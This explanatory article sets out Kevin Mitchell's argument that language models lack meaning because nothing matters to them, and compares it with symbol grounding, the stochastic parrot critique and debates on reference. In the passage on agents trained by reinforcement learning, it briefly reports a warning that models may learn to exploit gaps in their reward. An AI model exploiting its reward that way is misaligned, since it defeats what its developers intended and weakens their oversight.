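# Kevin Mitchell on why large language models do not understand meaning

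## What has Kevin Mitchell said about language models and understanding?

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin who runs the blog Wiring the Brain, writes about how brains develop and how living things come to control what they do. His first book, *Innate* (2018), describes how genes and the accidents of development wire each brain differently. Audiences kept asking him what that left of free will. In *Free Agents* (2023), he answered that organisms are agents that act for their own reasons and are not merely driven by physical causes. Computers play a small part in this work, but *Free Agents* ends with a short epilogue on artificial intelligence. In it, Mitchell doubts that large language models (the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) understand what people say to them in the way a person would.

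Researchers were already debating whether large language models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed that debate in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022). (Melanie Mitchell works at the Santa Fe Institute and is a different person from Kevin Mitchell.) The debate has continued, and in a 2026 survey Millière and a colleague trace it to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

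### How a language model learns from text

Engineers make a language model by training a neural network to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token.

Take a passage that begins "The glass fell off the table and", and pretend that the vocabulary has only three words in it. The network gives *broke* a probability of 0.5, *bounced* 0.3 and *sang* 0.2. The passage goes on with *broke*. The program works out a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word, which here is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. It then shifts the network's internal numbers (its weights) slightly, in whatever direction would have made the penalty smaller. If *broke* gets 0.6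 on the next pass, the penalty drops to 0.51. Had the network given *broke* only 0.01, the penalty would have been 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Training drives down the average penalty over a very large body of text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, N is the number of tokens, and the vertical bar means "given everything before it".

Under this formula, "statistical patterns in text" are whatever regularities lower L. Some are trivial, such as the rarity of verbs right after "the". Others are more complex, such as those in a chess record, where keeping track of the pieces' positions helps in predicting the next line. The formula does not specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities, which is one reason people who agree on how the models learn can disagree about whether they understand. Introducing Fedorenko's neuroscience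 in *BI 144 Emily M. Bender and Ev Fedorenko*, the host of the Brain Inspired podcast said that next-word prediction also seems to account for a large part of people's language abilities.

After this stage, a network can continue documents but is not much use for answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Many then connect the model to tools. A control program reads the model's output, runs any command in it, such as a web search or a piece of code, and adds the result to the text the model works from next. The combination is a language-model agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this design as the reverse of biological control: nervous systems evolved to regulate behaviour under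 feedback, and even single-celled organisms couple sensing to action, while developers usually build a language-model agent's predictor first and add the feedback loop afterwards. Mitchell's 2023 epilogue best fits the predictor alone.

### The argument in the epilogue

Mitchell (2023) begins by acknowledging the strengths of deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. It was inspired by the layered architecture of the cerebral cortex, and he thinks it is well suited to finding regularities in huge amounts of data. The networks abstract higher-order patterns from examples instead of just storing them, and can produce new images or text that resemble their training data. Some conversations with them give such a strong impression of understanding that users have attributed sentience to them.

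Mitchell observes that a question can quickly defeat even the most sophisticated systems if it describes a situation that is absent from their training data but that people handle easily. He concludes that if the models have any kind of "understanding" (the quotation marks are his), "it does not seem to be the kind that humans have". This is much weaker than a flat denial, because it is conditional, describes only how things seem, and compares models with people without setting a minimum for understanding in general. Someone could accept it and still hold that language models understand in some other way.

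Mitchell attributes the failures to a lack of causal understanding. A model may "know" that Y often follows X but not why. Night always follows day, for example, but day does not cause night. To find out whether X causes Y, someone has to intervene by preventing X and seeing whether Y still happens. With the falling glass, that would mean catching a few glasses on the way down. Watching is not enough, in Mitchell's view, because cases where X fails to occur and everything else stays the same often never arise on their own. Text can report interventions that other people made, but this argument does not settle how much a model can learn from such reports.

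Animals, by contrast, have to move around and cope with surprises to stay alive. They can't train on millions of data points, draw megawatts of power or take their time computing when a predator is approaching. Mitchell suggests that these limits may be what drives animals to abstract general causal principles, since an animal with only a handful of experiences has to extract a rule from them. The idea is attractive, but it is the most speculative step in the epilogue. He hedges it with "may in fact" and offers no experiment to support it. Even if he is right about how evolution produced generalisation, engineers with more data and power could achieve it another way.

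Mitchell's epilogue then turns to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can handle new problems of all kinds, as people do. He writes that such intelligence "will not arise" in systems that only passively receive data, because they need to act on the world and see how the data change in response. He is more tentative about what would work. Generally intelligent systems "may thus have to be embodied", though a software entity in a simulated environment would count as well as a robot. He also suggests that general intelligence "may have to be earned through the exercise of agency".

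Mitchell's hedges are easy to drop when restating his views. In *Natural and artificial intelligence*, the writer Manuel Alfonseca (2026) warmly recommends the five-page epilogue and quotes its closing thought, that "to get intelligence you may have to build an intelligence". But Alfonseca also says it is clear that current programs cannot interact causally with the world, and that strong artificial intelligence will require a radical change of paradigm. Mitchell's text makes neither claim in that form. The claim about current programs was already wrong when Alfonseca made it in January 2026, because language-model agents were by then running code and reacting to the results.

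### Goals that anchor meaning

In a 2023 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, host Paul Middlebrooks asked Mitchell what an artificial system would need to have free will. Mitchell proposed asking first what it would need to be intelligent. He said it would have to generalise, recognising in a new situation the dynamics of one it already knew. It would also have to act, he said, because intelligence in nature is useful because it produces appropriate behaviour, and because the system would need to act to tell real causes from correlations.

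A system that acts needs some reason to do one thing and not another, and Mitchell thought this might require a master function, comparable to an organism's need to stay alive, that "anchors purpose and meaning and value". He said that for living things, a signal has to be *for* something as well as *about* something. Reasons make an action better or worse relative to a goal, and a system without this normativity might never become an agent.

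Middlebrooks asked Mitchell whether the goal had to be survival, or whether an engineer could set some other goal from outside. Mitchell said he had an intuition that there is something special about life, but found it hard to articulate. He described being alive as a state in which an organism's parts constrain one another in ways that keep the whole organisation going, and he saw this as the anchor of meaning. But he also thought that people could probably build an artificial system with that kind of architecture, and that its master function might be something other than self-preservation. He called it "very much" an open question whether a general intelligence would have to be a form of artificial life.

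Mitchell said all of this in answer to a question about artificial agents and general intelligence, not about whether the word "glass" means anything to a chatbot. A full argument that language models do not understand meaning has to be put together from his wider theory. Roughly, the argument is that things have meaning for a system only in relation to some goal of its own, and a language model has no goal of its own, so nothing in the text it handles has meaning for it. Mitchell comes close to asserting the first premise, though he qualifies it as at least how natural systems work. The premise about language models and the conclusion are both inferences from his picture of them as passive learners. Critics who attack the whole argument as Mitchell's stated view are attacking a reconstruction, though a reasonable one.

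### Statements since 2023

Mitchell's later comments on the subject are sparse. In June 2025 he talked with Balazs Kegl on a podcast about free agency, nested selves and artificial agents. Kegl's running order has a segment headed "AGI vs _an_ AGI", which recalls the epilogue's distinction between building intelligence and building an intelligence, followed by one on agency in the computer game Minecraft. The heading alone does not show whether Mitchell had changed his mind. His academic work has meanwhile dealt with brains and organisms. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* discusses a paper he wrote with his graduate student Henry Potter on why accounts of living systems need a broader notion of cause than mechanism alone.

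Mitchell's blog post of 2 November 2026, *Could AI become conscious?*, is more informative, although its subject is consciousness (Mitchell, 2026). In it, he responds to an article in *Nature* by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who hold that current AI is not conscious and that future digital systems are extremely unlikely to be. Mitchell sees no good reason to think current systems are conscious, but he finds the claim about future systems "a stretch".

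Along the way he returns to language models, using a calculator as a comparison. He asks whether multiplying is something the calculator *does* or just an operation that happens inside it. By analogy, he writes, one could argue that the apparent reasoning of Claude or ChatGPT is "a bunch of happenings within some computer circuits somewhere". He had drawn the same distinction in the 2023 interview, where he said that rocks, planets and electrons do not do anything, and that things merely happen to them or in them. The calculator comparison applies his account of agency to language models more directly than anything in the epilogue, though he presents the conclusion only as something one could argue.

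People disagree about how far the comparison between language models and calculators holds. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming doubts confident verdicts on either side of the question of whether these models are conscious. He thinks people will have to study them in psychological as well as computational terms, because networks with billions of parameters have developed capacities that until recently seemed to belong to minds. Calculators do not need to be studied in psychological terms. This difference does not show that a language model does its own reasoning, but it means that the comparison alone cannot settle whether it does.

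The post also bears on whether Mitchell thinks understanding requires biology. He denies that the brain is a computer in the sense of a device that strings together binary logical steps. But he thinks scientists can describe much of what brains do as abstract functions, such as weighing evidence until it reaches a threshold, and he sees little evidence in the *Nature* article that the living material itself is essential to consciousness. This is consistent with his openness in 2023 to an artificial agent. His position on both present and future systems has hardly changed.

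### Failures and requirements

The emphasis has since changed, though. The epilogue mixes two sorts of claim, the first of which is empirical. Mitchell claimed in 2023 that language models break down on novel questions, do not grasp causal relations, and generalise badly from what they have learned. Anyone can test these claims, and the results can change with each generation of models. In November 2026 Mitchell described the systems as apparently capable of reasoning, adding "(well!)", and a month later Fleming wrote of "staggering advances in mathematics" by AI within a few weeks.

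The other claim is conceptual. It holds that nothing can have meaning for a system unless the system has something at stake. Test scores don't bear on this directly. On this view, a model might answer every novel question correctly and still only be carrying out operations, with nobody there to whom the answers matter. Nor do a model's mistakes show that meaning depends on goals, since a creature with plenty at stake can also be very bad at unfamiliar problems. In the epilogue, Mitchell treated the failures as a symptom of the models' lack of agency. As the failures grow rarer, more of his case has to rest on the theory of agency.

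## How do signals gain meaning for a living thing, and what would a language model lack?

Mitchell's theory of meaning is a theory of living things. *Free Agents* presents it as an evolutionary story that starts with the first cells, and two papers that Mitchell wrote with Henry Potter give a more exact version. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask what a system needs if the whole of it, and not just some part inside it, is to count as the cause of what it does. Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, turn to brains, and draw on Mitchell's 2023 preprint *The Origins of Meaning*. The argument is spread across these works. Reconstructed as numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

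1. A living thing has to keep working to maintain itself, or it dies.
2. Some states of its body and surroundings help it to do that and others get in the way, so things can go well or badly for it.
3. A signal that correlates with one of those states can therefore be useful to it as well as informative.
4. Evolution and learning preserve the useful responses, so patterns inside the organism come to guide what it does because of what they mean to it.

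A rock lasts because it is hard and chemically inert, but an organism has to keep rebuilding itself. Its chemical reactions rebuild the structures that make those reactions possible, even as its atoms are replaced. This takes energy, so the organism has to find food, and food matters to it in a way that nothing matters to a rock.

Potter and Mitchell mostly explain what is good or bad for an organism by its evolutionary history. Sugar means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors did well by swimming towards it, and natural selection built that record into the cell. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue instead that a bacterium's metabolism, the process that produces the cell and its membrane, determines which chemicals are nutrients and which are poisons. The two accounts usually agree, but they differ over a new industrial toxin that no bacterium has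 ever met. The toxin is bad for the cell today, although nothing in the cell's ancestry has given it a meaning. Mitchell seems to want both accounts, since on Brain Inspired he based meaning on how an organism's parts keep the whole going. The difference matters for machines because a trained network has a history of something like selection but does not build or repair itself.

### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

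Take an *E. coli* cell in water that has more sugar on one side than the other. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken by turns that leave it pointing in a more or less random direction. It cannot steer towards the sugar, but it can change how often it turns. Receptors on its surface bind sugar molecules, and the cell in effect compares the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago:

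s = c(now) − c(a moment ago)

If s is positive, the cell delays its next turn. As Potter and Mitchell note, it responds to changes as it moves rather than to absolute levels.

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the cell swims 20 micrometres a second. It turns after an average of 1 second when the sugar is not increasing and 1.5 seconds when it is. Half its runs happen to point towards the sugar and half away. An average run towards the sugar covers 30 micrometres and an average run away covers 20, so each pair of runs brings the cell 10 micrometres closer to the sugar in 2.5 seconds. The cell therefore drifts towards the sugar at 4 micrometres a second, with no map of where the sugar is.

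The signal s is *about* the sugar because it indicates whether the concentration is rising along the cell's path. It is *for* getting food, which it helps the cell do by delaying the next turn. Potter and Mitchell draw this distinction for patterns of activity in nervous systems, but it fits the bacterium well. Correlation alone can at most make a signal about something, not for something. The depth of a puddle correlates with recent rain, and a passer-by can use it to estimate how much fell. But nothing in the puddle uses its depth, and the depth cannot misrepresent the rainfall.

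A bacterium can be mistaken, in a minimal sense. Researchers can fool it with a molecule that fits its receptors but that it cannot use as food. The molecule triggers a positive signal, and the cell swims toward higher concentrations of it but gets no food. The chemical reactions all happen as usual, so the signal is wrong only because its function is to guide the cell to food.

Not every bad result is an error of this sort. The cell may turn away while the sugar is rising, but this is bad luck, since its strategy only works on average. If someone has mixed poison into the sugar, the cell dies even though its signal about the sugar was accurate.

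The whole cell is also what gains or loses. Potter and Mitchell point out that a cell's metabolic state affects how it responds to a given chemical, and that bacteria combine such signals with temperature and acidity. From this they argue that the whole bacterium acts, rather than one pathway inside it. A thermostat's sensor is about the temperature of a room and for keeping the room warm, and it can be wrong. But if the heating fails, the people in the house get cold and the thermostat is unharmed.

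### From reflexes to thoughts

In the bacterium, the signal works almost like a command. Potter and Mitchell call this kind of meaning pragmatic, because it consists in responding suitably to the stimulus. Simple nervous systems often work in a similar way. A lamprey, an eel-like fish, moves away from a large looming shadow, which may be a predator, and towards a small moving object, which may be prey. It can do this without having a belief about predators that it could also use for other purposes.

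More complex brains have layers of neurons between sensing and acting, so a pattern of activity can indicate that a predator is near without triggering any particular movement. Potter and Mitchell call such patterns semantic because they are indicative rather than imperative, more like "there is a pike in the reeds" than "swim away". Other parts of the brain can combine this information with hunger, memory and current plans, so the animal may flee, hide or carry on feeding. The pattern's meaning now depends on a web of connections rather than on one response. The animal builds these connections by moving around and exploring, and they store what things are like, what they cause and what the animal can do with them.

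The hardest step to defend is the last one, that patterns guide action *because of* what they mean. A skeptic could object that neurons simply fire when other neurons make them fire, and that meaning is a commentary people add afterwards. Potter and Mitchell reply partly by arguing that the general pattern of a neuron's inputs, rather than their exact arrangement, makes the difference to the outcome. If a neuron fires whenever it receives at least ten electrical pulses within a short window, it will fire however those ten are arranged, but it won't fire if it receives only five.

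The rest of their reply concerns history and uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between the event that sets a process off (its triggering cause) and the events that built the process (its structuring causes). Turning the key starts a car, but only because someone wired the ignition to the engine. Similarly, an animal is wired to flee in response to a certain pattern because that pattern has gone along with predators and responding to it has benefited the animal or its ancestors. Explaining why the pattern leads to flight therefore requires mentioning predators.

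The argument about detail also applies to computers, and Potter and Mitchell compare thoughts with software, whose abstract steps constrain the flow of electrons in a chip. So any difference between animals and computers has to rest mostly on history. A sceptic can answer that the animal's present wiring fully explains what it does, however that wiring came about, and that an exact copy of the animal with no past would flee just the same. Potter and Mitchell explain well why the animal has that wiring, but it is less clear that meaning adds anything when the animal acts. Mitchell admitted on Brain Inspired that even after writing the book he found it hard to escape the idea that it's "just the physical machinery working". He has since raised a similar suspicion about chatbots.

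People also understand many things that have no bearing on survival, such as the fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mitchell's theory can partly explain this. Once patterns are no longer tied to particular actions, a brain can combine them in ways that natural selection never favoured directly. Barandiaran and Almendros add that norms need not be biological. A person's habits and projects support one another and make up an identity, which brings norms of its own. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write the lines of a paper correctly. A mathematician with a gap in her proof likewise has something at stake, even though her survival doesn't depend on it.

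This helps, but it weakens the link between stakes and understanding. A student who does not care about primes can still follow Euclid's proof. One could reply that she cares about other things, and that this is enough for things to have meaning for her. Having something at stake may then explain why there is someone who can understand, but not what she understands or whether she is right.

It also raises the question of why a network of trained dispositions could not have norms if a network of habits can. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that habits sustain themselves through what a person does, whereas a language model is not the product of its own activity, and using it does not change its weights.

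### Applying the theory to a language model

Neither of the papers with Potter applies the theory to language models, so this is an inference from it. For a reader, the sentence "The glass fell off the table and broke" is about a glass, and it may be for something, such as warning a person with bare feet. A model that completes the sentence well has internal states that correlate with facts about glass, or at least with how people write about it. But if it writes "bounced" instead of "broke" and the reader treads on a splinter, the model is no worse off. Since nothing goes well or badly for the model, its text is about things only for its users.

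Potter and Mitchell list eight criteria for being an agent. They consider all eight necessary, but think each can be met to varying degrees. The right-hand column of this table applies their criteria to a language model without tools or a control program.

| Criterion | A bacterium | A language model (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy: staying physically distinct from the surroundings | Builds and repairs its own membrane | People build, power and repair the hardware |
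| Persistence | Lasts through constant chemical work | Lasts as a stored file, more as a rock does |
| Endogenous activity: activity that starts from within | Is active even when nothing outside changes | Computes only when a prompt or program starts it |
| Holistic integration: parts that depend on the whole | Responds to food according to the state of the whole cell | Combines information from across the text it is given |
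| Low-level indeterminacy | Has molecular noise | Runs on hardware designed to suppress noise; software can add chance to the choice of tokens |
| Multiple realisability: insensitivity to fine detail | Responds to how many receptors bind sugar, not to which ones | Can run on different chips |
| Historicity: a past that shapes present responses | Evolution | Training |
| Agent-level normativity: good and bad for the whole | Starves if it finds no food | No clear way to gain or lose |

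A language model does well on multiple realisability and has a history of a sort, but it is weakest on sustaining itself. Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar result by a different argument. They require an agent to produce or sustain itself, to generate its own norms, and to be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two requirements and partly fails the third.

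Training penalizes a model's wrong predictions, but Barandiaran and Almendros call this penalty "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". They describe the model's output as purpose-structured, meaning that it is structured by the purposes of the people who wrote the training text, although the model has no purposes of its own.

One of their supporting points is out of date. They say that a model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it, and they take this as a sign that it lacks norms. Developers now train reasoning models to evaluate their own steps, as the paper describes, and these models often correct themselves midway. This does not give a model a stake in being right, but it means that a system can detect errors without such a stake.

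### Could training or an engineer supply the goal?

Natural selection shaped bacteria to pursue survival without their choosing that goal, and training might shape a network's goals in a comparable way. Potter and Mitchell allow for this possibility. They write that meaning drives systems that come from "an evolution-like selection process that rewards persistence", and they do not claim that living organisms are the only possible agents.

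Suppose a model trained on chess records develops an internal state that tracks where the white bishop is. Training strengthened that state because the state lowered the penalty for wrong predictions. The state is about the bishop, it is for predicting the next move, and it is wrong if the bishop is not where the state indicates. If meaning requires only this kind of history, the model has some meaning.

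Mitchell could point to the words "rewards persistence", since a network in training does not have to do anything to keep existing. Companies keep and copy their successful models and retire the others, which looks more like selection for persistence. But selection by outsiders does not seem to create a stake in something that has none. Farmers choose which cows to breed, but a cow has a stake in what happens to it because it is a living body that can starve or fall ill, whether or not a farmer chose its parents.

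So the objection works against a purely historical version of the theory, but not against one that requires self-maintenance. Defenders of the stricter version have to explain why self-maintenance is the only goal that can give signals meaning. Mitchell has not settled this, and on Brain Inspired he left open whether the goal has to be self-preservation.

An engineer could write a program that has to earn money to rent its own servers, and that the server company deletes if its balance reaches zero. A falling balance would be a signal about the program's funds that the program uses to stay in existence, and misreading it could get the program deleted. Such a program would be much closer to the bacterium than a chatbot is. Still, other people would make and repair the computers, and the program would be as intact with one euro left as with a thousand, whereas a starving cell is already breaking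 down. Whether that difference matters depends on how much of self-maintenance the theory needs, and Mitchell's criteria, which are matters of degree, give no cut-off.

### Agents with assigned goals

Suppose someone tells a language-model agent to buy a train ticket to Cork for under 30 euros. The model requests a list of trains, the control program fetches it, the model picks one, and the payment fails. The error message is about the payment, and the system uses it to try to get the ticket, perhaps by paying again. If it books the wrong day, it has made a mistake by the standard of its goal. This example shares nearly everything with the bacterium example, except that missing the train is bad for the passenger and not for the agent.

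*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* helps show where the goal is in an AI agent. In the standard design, the control program holds the list of tools, the memory, the retry rules and the stopping conditions, and the model receives these only when the program writes them into its input. The task also arrives as text, so changing one line can give the same model a different task, such as finding flights to Lisbon. A bacterium's need for food, by contrast, is not an instruction that someone can replace.

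Barandiaran and Almendros accept that adding memory, planning and tools to a language model makes it more of a source of its own behaviour, since its earlier outputs help to determine what it does next. But they deny that the resulting system is a genuine agent, because it still does not sustain itself or set its own norms. They compare the model without these additions to Leonard Shelby, the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. The comparison also suggests that external memory is not what matters most, since Shelby depends on it and is still a living person who can die.

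The division between model and control program is also becoming less sharp. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how a model can then learn which tool to choose, when to stop and how to recover from a failure. It also warns that such a model may learn to exploit gaps in its reward instead of doing what its developers intended. A model that does this has a goal that nobody assigned to it, and in a thin sense the goal is its own. On Mitchell's theory, though, success would also have to matter to the model, and moving control into the model from another program does not make success matter to it.

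The philosophers Christian List and Frank Martela, who have each written about free will in AI, use a less demanding test. List asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to treat a system as having intentions, choosing between alternatives and controlling what it does. Martela applies a similar test to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and argues that its behaviour makes sense only if we treat it as having goals and intentions. He does not claim that this makes Voyager conscious.

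Mitchell cannot easily dismiss this approach. *Beyond Mechanism* draws on List's own work with Peter Menzies to argue for higher-level causes. Potter and Mitchell also call it "invaluable and arguably indispensable" to explain what organisms do by treating them as agents with intentions. If such explanations are evidence of agency in a mouse, they should be evidence of it to some degree in Voyager. But Potter and Mitchell also require an agent's reasons to belong to the whole system, because the whole system gains or loses by acting on them. So two people could agree about every move Voyager makes and still disagree about whether finding a diamond means anything to it.

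## How does the argument differ from symbol grounding and the "stochastic parrot" critique?

Most of the well-known arguments against understanding in language models are based on the claim that models lack a connection to the world, or to what people mean when they write. These arguments do not depend on whether anything matters to a model. Researchers disagree sharply about whether models can understand language. Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

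The survey item combines several questions that Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer separate. One is whether it is a category error to say that a model understands, as it would be to say that a library has read its books. Another is whether models form concepts, the causal mental models that people use to predict, explain and test things. A third is whether models without such concepts can achieve the same results through correlations on a vast scale, perhaps as a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. Kevin Mitchell's 2023 objection that models lack causal knowledge is about concepts. His argument from stakes is closer to the category-error claim, except that he thinks people could probably build an artificial system that has something at stake.

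### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where looking up a word just leads to more Chinese words. He thought it would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since people have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language.

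A learner does not need a separate link to the world for every word. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network and examines how many words someone must already know to learn the rest from definitions. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could pick out a zebra on first seeing one.

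Harnad proposed grounding the starting vocabulary in the senses. The system would keep copies of its sensory inputs so that it could judge how alike two of them are. A neural network would then learn which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them, and would attach a name to whatever has those features. The copies alone would not be enough, because a camera image stands for something only when someone interprets it. To pass his behavioural test, the finished system would have to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admitted that passing would not guarantee that the system had captured subjective meaning.

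Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks among them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his target is therefore narrower than that of the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he could not read. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) takes Searle's argument to set the task of explaining how a whole system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. Kevin Mitchell would presumably reply that no neuron understands Chinese either, and that the whole organism, with its needs and its history, does the understanding. Harnad's solution requires a system to have sensors and categories, but does not require it to have needs.

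### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a related argument to language models. They were explicit about what they meant by meaning. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of things people intend to communicate. Meaning is then a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

On this account, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression e with an intention i that people can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A collection of text contains many expressions but no intentions, so a system that has only text is missing the intention from every pair.

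In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. Later it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages drew that reply before. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

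Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's models do much better, though that could be only because people have written down so much advice about bears. Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Unlike their definition of meaning, this prediction can be tested against evidence.

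Bender and Koller think a system needs evidence of what people are talking about and why in order to learn meaning. It might get some from photographs paired with text, or from records of conversations that show whether a message succeeded. Children seem to need such evidence too. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Bender and Koller concede that even a collection of code contains a little of this evidence, since programmers' tests pair inputs with outputs. Their argument covers only systems trained on nothing but text prediction, so it does not strictly apply to a chatbot that developers have also trained on people's ratings and the results of running code.

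The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that the text has no communicative intent behind it and no model of the world or the reader's state of mind, and that readers supply the coherence because people interpret fluent text by imagining someone who meant it. Part of the evidence at the time came from BERT, an early language model that had nearly matched people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer recount that its score fell to chance once researchers changed the test so that words such as "not" no longer gave away the answers. BERT was therefore taking a shortcut on that test, but later models do not necessarily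 do the same.

Much of the parrot paper is about harm. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender, Gebru and colleagues do not propose adding sensors to make a language model a real speaker. They suggest distinguishing real communicative intent from mere control over a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is closer to Mitchell's concern than anything in Harnad, because an accountable speaker has something to lose by being wrong, although a company can be accountable for its chatbot's answers while the chatbot has nothing to lose.

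### Four ways of dealing with "hot"

The word "hot" shows how these requirements come apart. The last column of this table is an inference from Mitchell's theory.

| System | Can it pick out hot things? | Does it have evidence of what people mean by "hot"? | Does heat matter to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | No | Only other words | No |
| Model with a heat camera | Yes | Some, from descriptions paired with images | No |
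| Robot with an assigned goal | Yes | Some, from instructions and corrections | Only to its owner |
| Cat | Yes, but without a name for them | Hardly any | Yes |

A text-only model has learned that "hot" appears near "stove" and "burn" and contrasts with "cold". If engineers add a heat camera and train the model on the images together with people's descriptions of them, it can find the hot ring on a hob. Harnad would then have much of what he asked for, and Bender and Koller could grant that the model had learned part of the meaning. In Potter and Mitchell's terms, the model now has a state that is about heat, but the temperature of the hob is still neither good nor bad for it.

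A kitchen robot's owner might tell it to keep its gripper away from anything above 60 °C. Like the agent buying a train ticket, the robot can make a mistake by the standard of its goal, but the goal is its owner's. If heat melted the gripper, that would be bad for the owner, but on Mitchell's theory it would be bad for the robot only if the robot had a stake in staying intact. A robot that repaired its own gripper, and needed it to get the power to keep running, would begin to have such a stake.

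A cat that steps on a hot hob pulls its paw away because heat destroys tissue it has to keep alive. The cat has the stake that language models lack, but it doesn't know the word "hot" and understands less English than any of the models appear to. So even if meaning requires a stake, having one is far from enough for understanding a language, and Mitchell's theory cannot simply replace the other two accounts. A dog that has learned to back away from the oven when its owner shouts "hot" has begun to meet the conditions set by both of those accounts.

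Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer also report a similar argument that a model cannot understand "tickle" because it has never felt one, and understanding the word means connecting it to a sensation. This differs from Kevin Mitchell's argument because it requires experience rather than a stake in what happens. A bacterium has a stake in finding sugar whether or not it feels anything, and a person who could not feel heat would still have good reason to avoid a hot hob.

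### Can a model's words refer to things?

Some philosophers reply that a text-only model can refer to hot things without sensors. Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) compares five positions on this and defends a sixth, that a model's words refer partly because of where the model got them and partly because of how it arranges them internally.

The argument from the words' origins starts with names. People call a man James because someone once gave him that name and others picked it up, not because he fits a description. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) set out Mandelkern and Linzen's version of this argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, then reject it. In one example, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats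 the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have a similar history of use. If so, "hot" in the model's output can refer to hot things.

Søgaard thinks history alone is too generous a test, because it would allow reference in a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. So he also appeals to structure. Models represent words as points in a space, and the arrangement of the points is similar enough across languages that researchers can align two of them and extract a bilingual dictionary without supplying any translations. They would match "hot" with "heiß" because the two words stand in similar relations to their neighbours. Researchers have found similar matches between language models and models trained on images. Søgaard argues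 that none of this would be possible if models had learned only syntax, or only how pieces of text relate to one another.

Bender and Koller anticipated this in 2020. They wrote that their conclusion would seem to be undermined if systems trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as systems trained on translations, though they could still argue that accurate translation might not require understanding. The image results are harder to dismiss than the dictionaries, which only connect text with more text. But Søgaard claims evidence only for what he calls weak reference, a connection between words and some other representation of the world, such as a set of images.

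### Does a speaker have to intend something?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's outputs mean nothing, whatever their history. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. Whether she means the animal or the sports equipment depends on what she has in mind, even if she has misidentified the object. If a model writes the same sentence with nothing in mind, there is no fact about which it means. Even borrowing a name takes an intention, they argue, following the philosopher Saul Kripke: someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. On their view, readers who learn something from a chatbot are attributing a meaning to its words, as they might if an ant happened to trace a sentence in the sand.

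Their case that models lack intentions is weaker than their case that speakers need them. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses. That is true of the initial vector, but later layers adjust it to the surrounding words, so "hot" ends up with different representations in a recipe for chilli and a warning about ovens. This removes one reason to think that a model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't show that it does.

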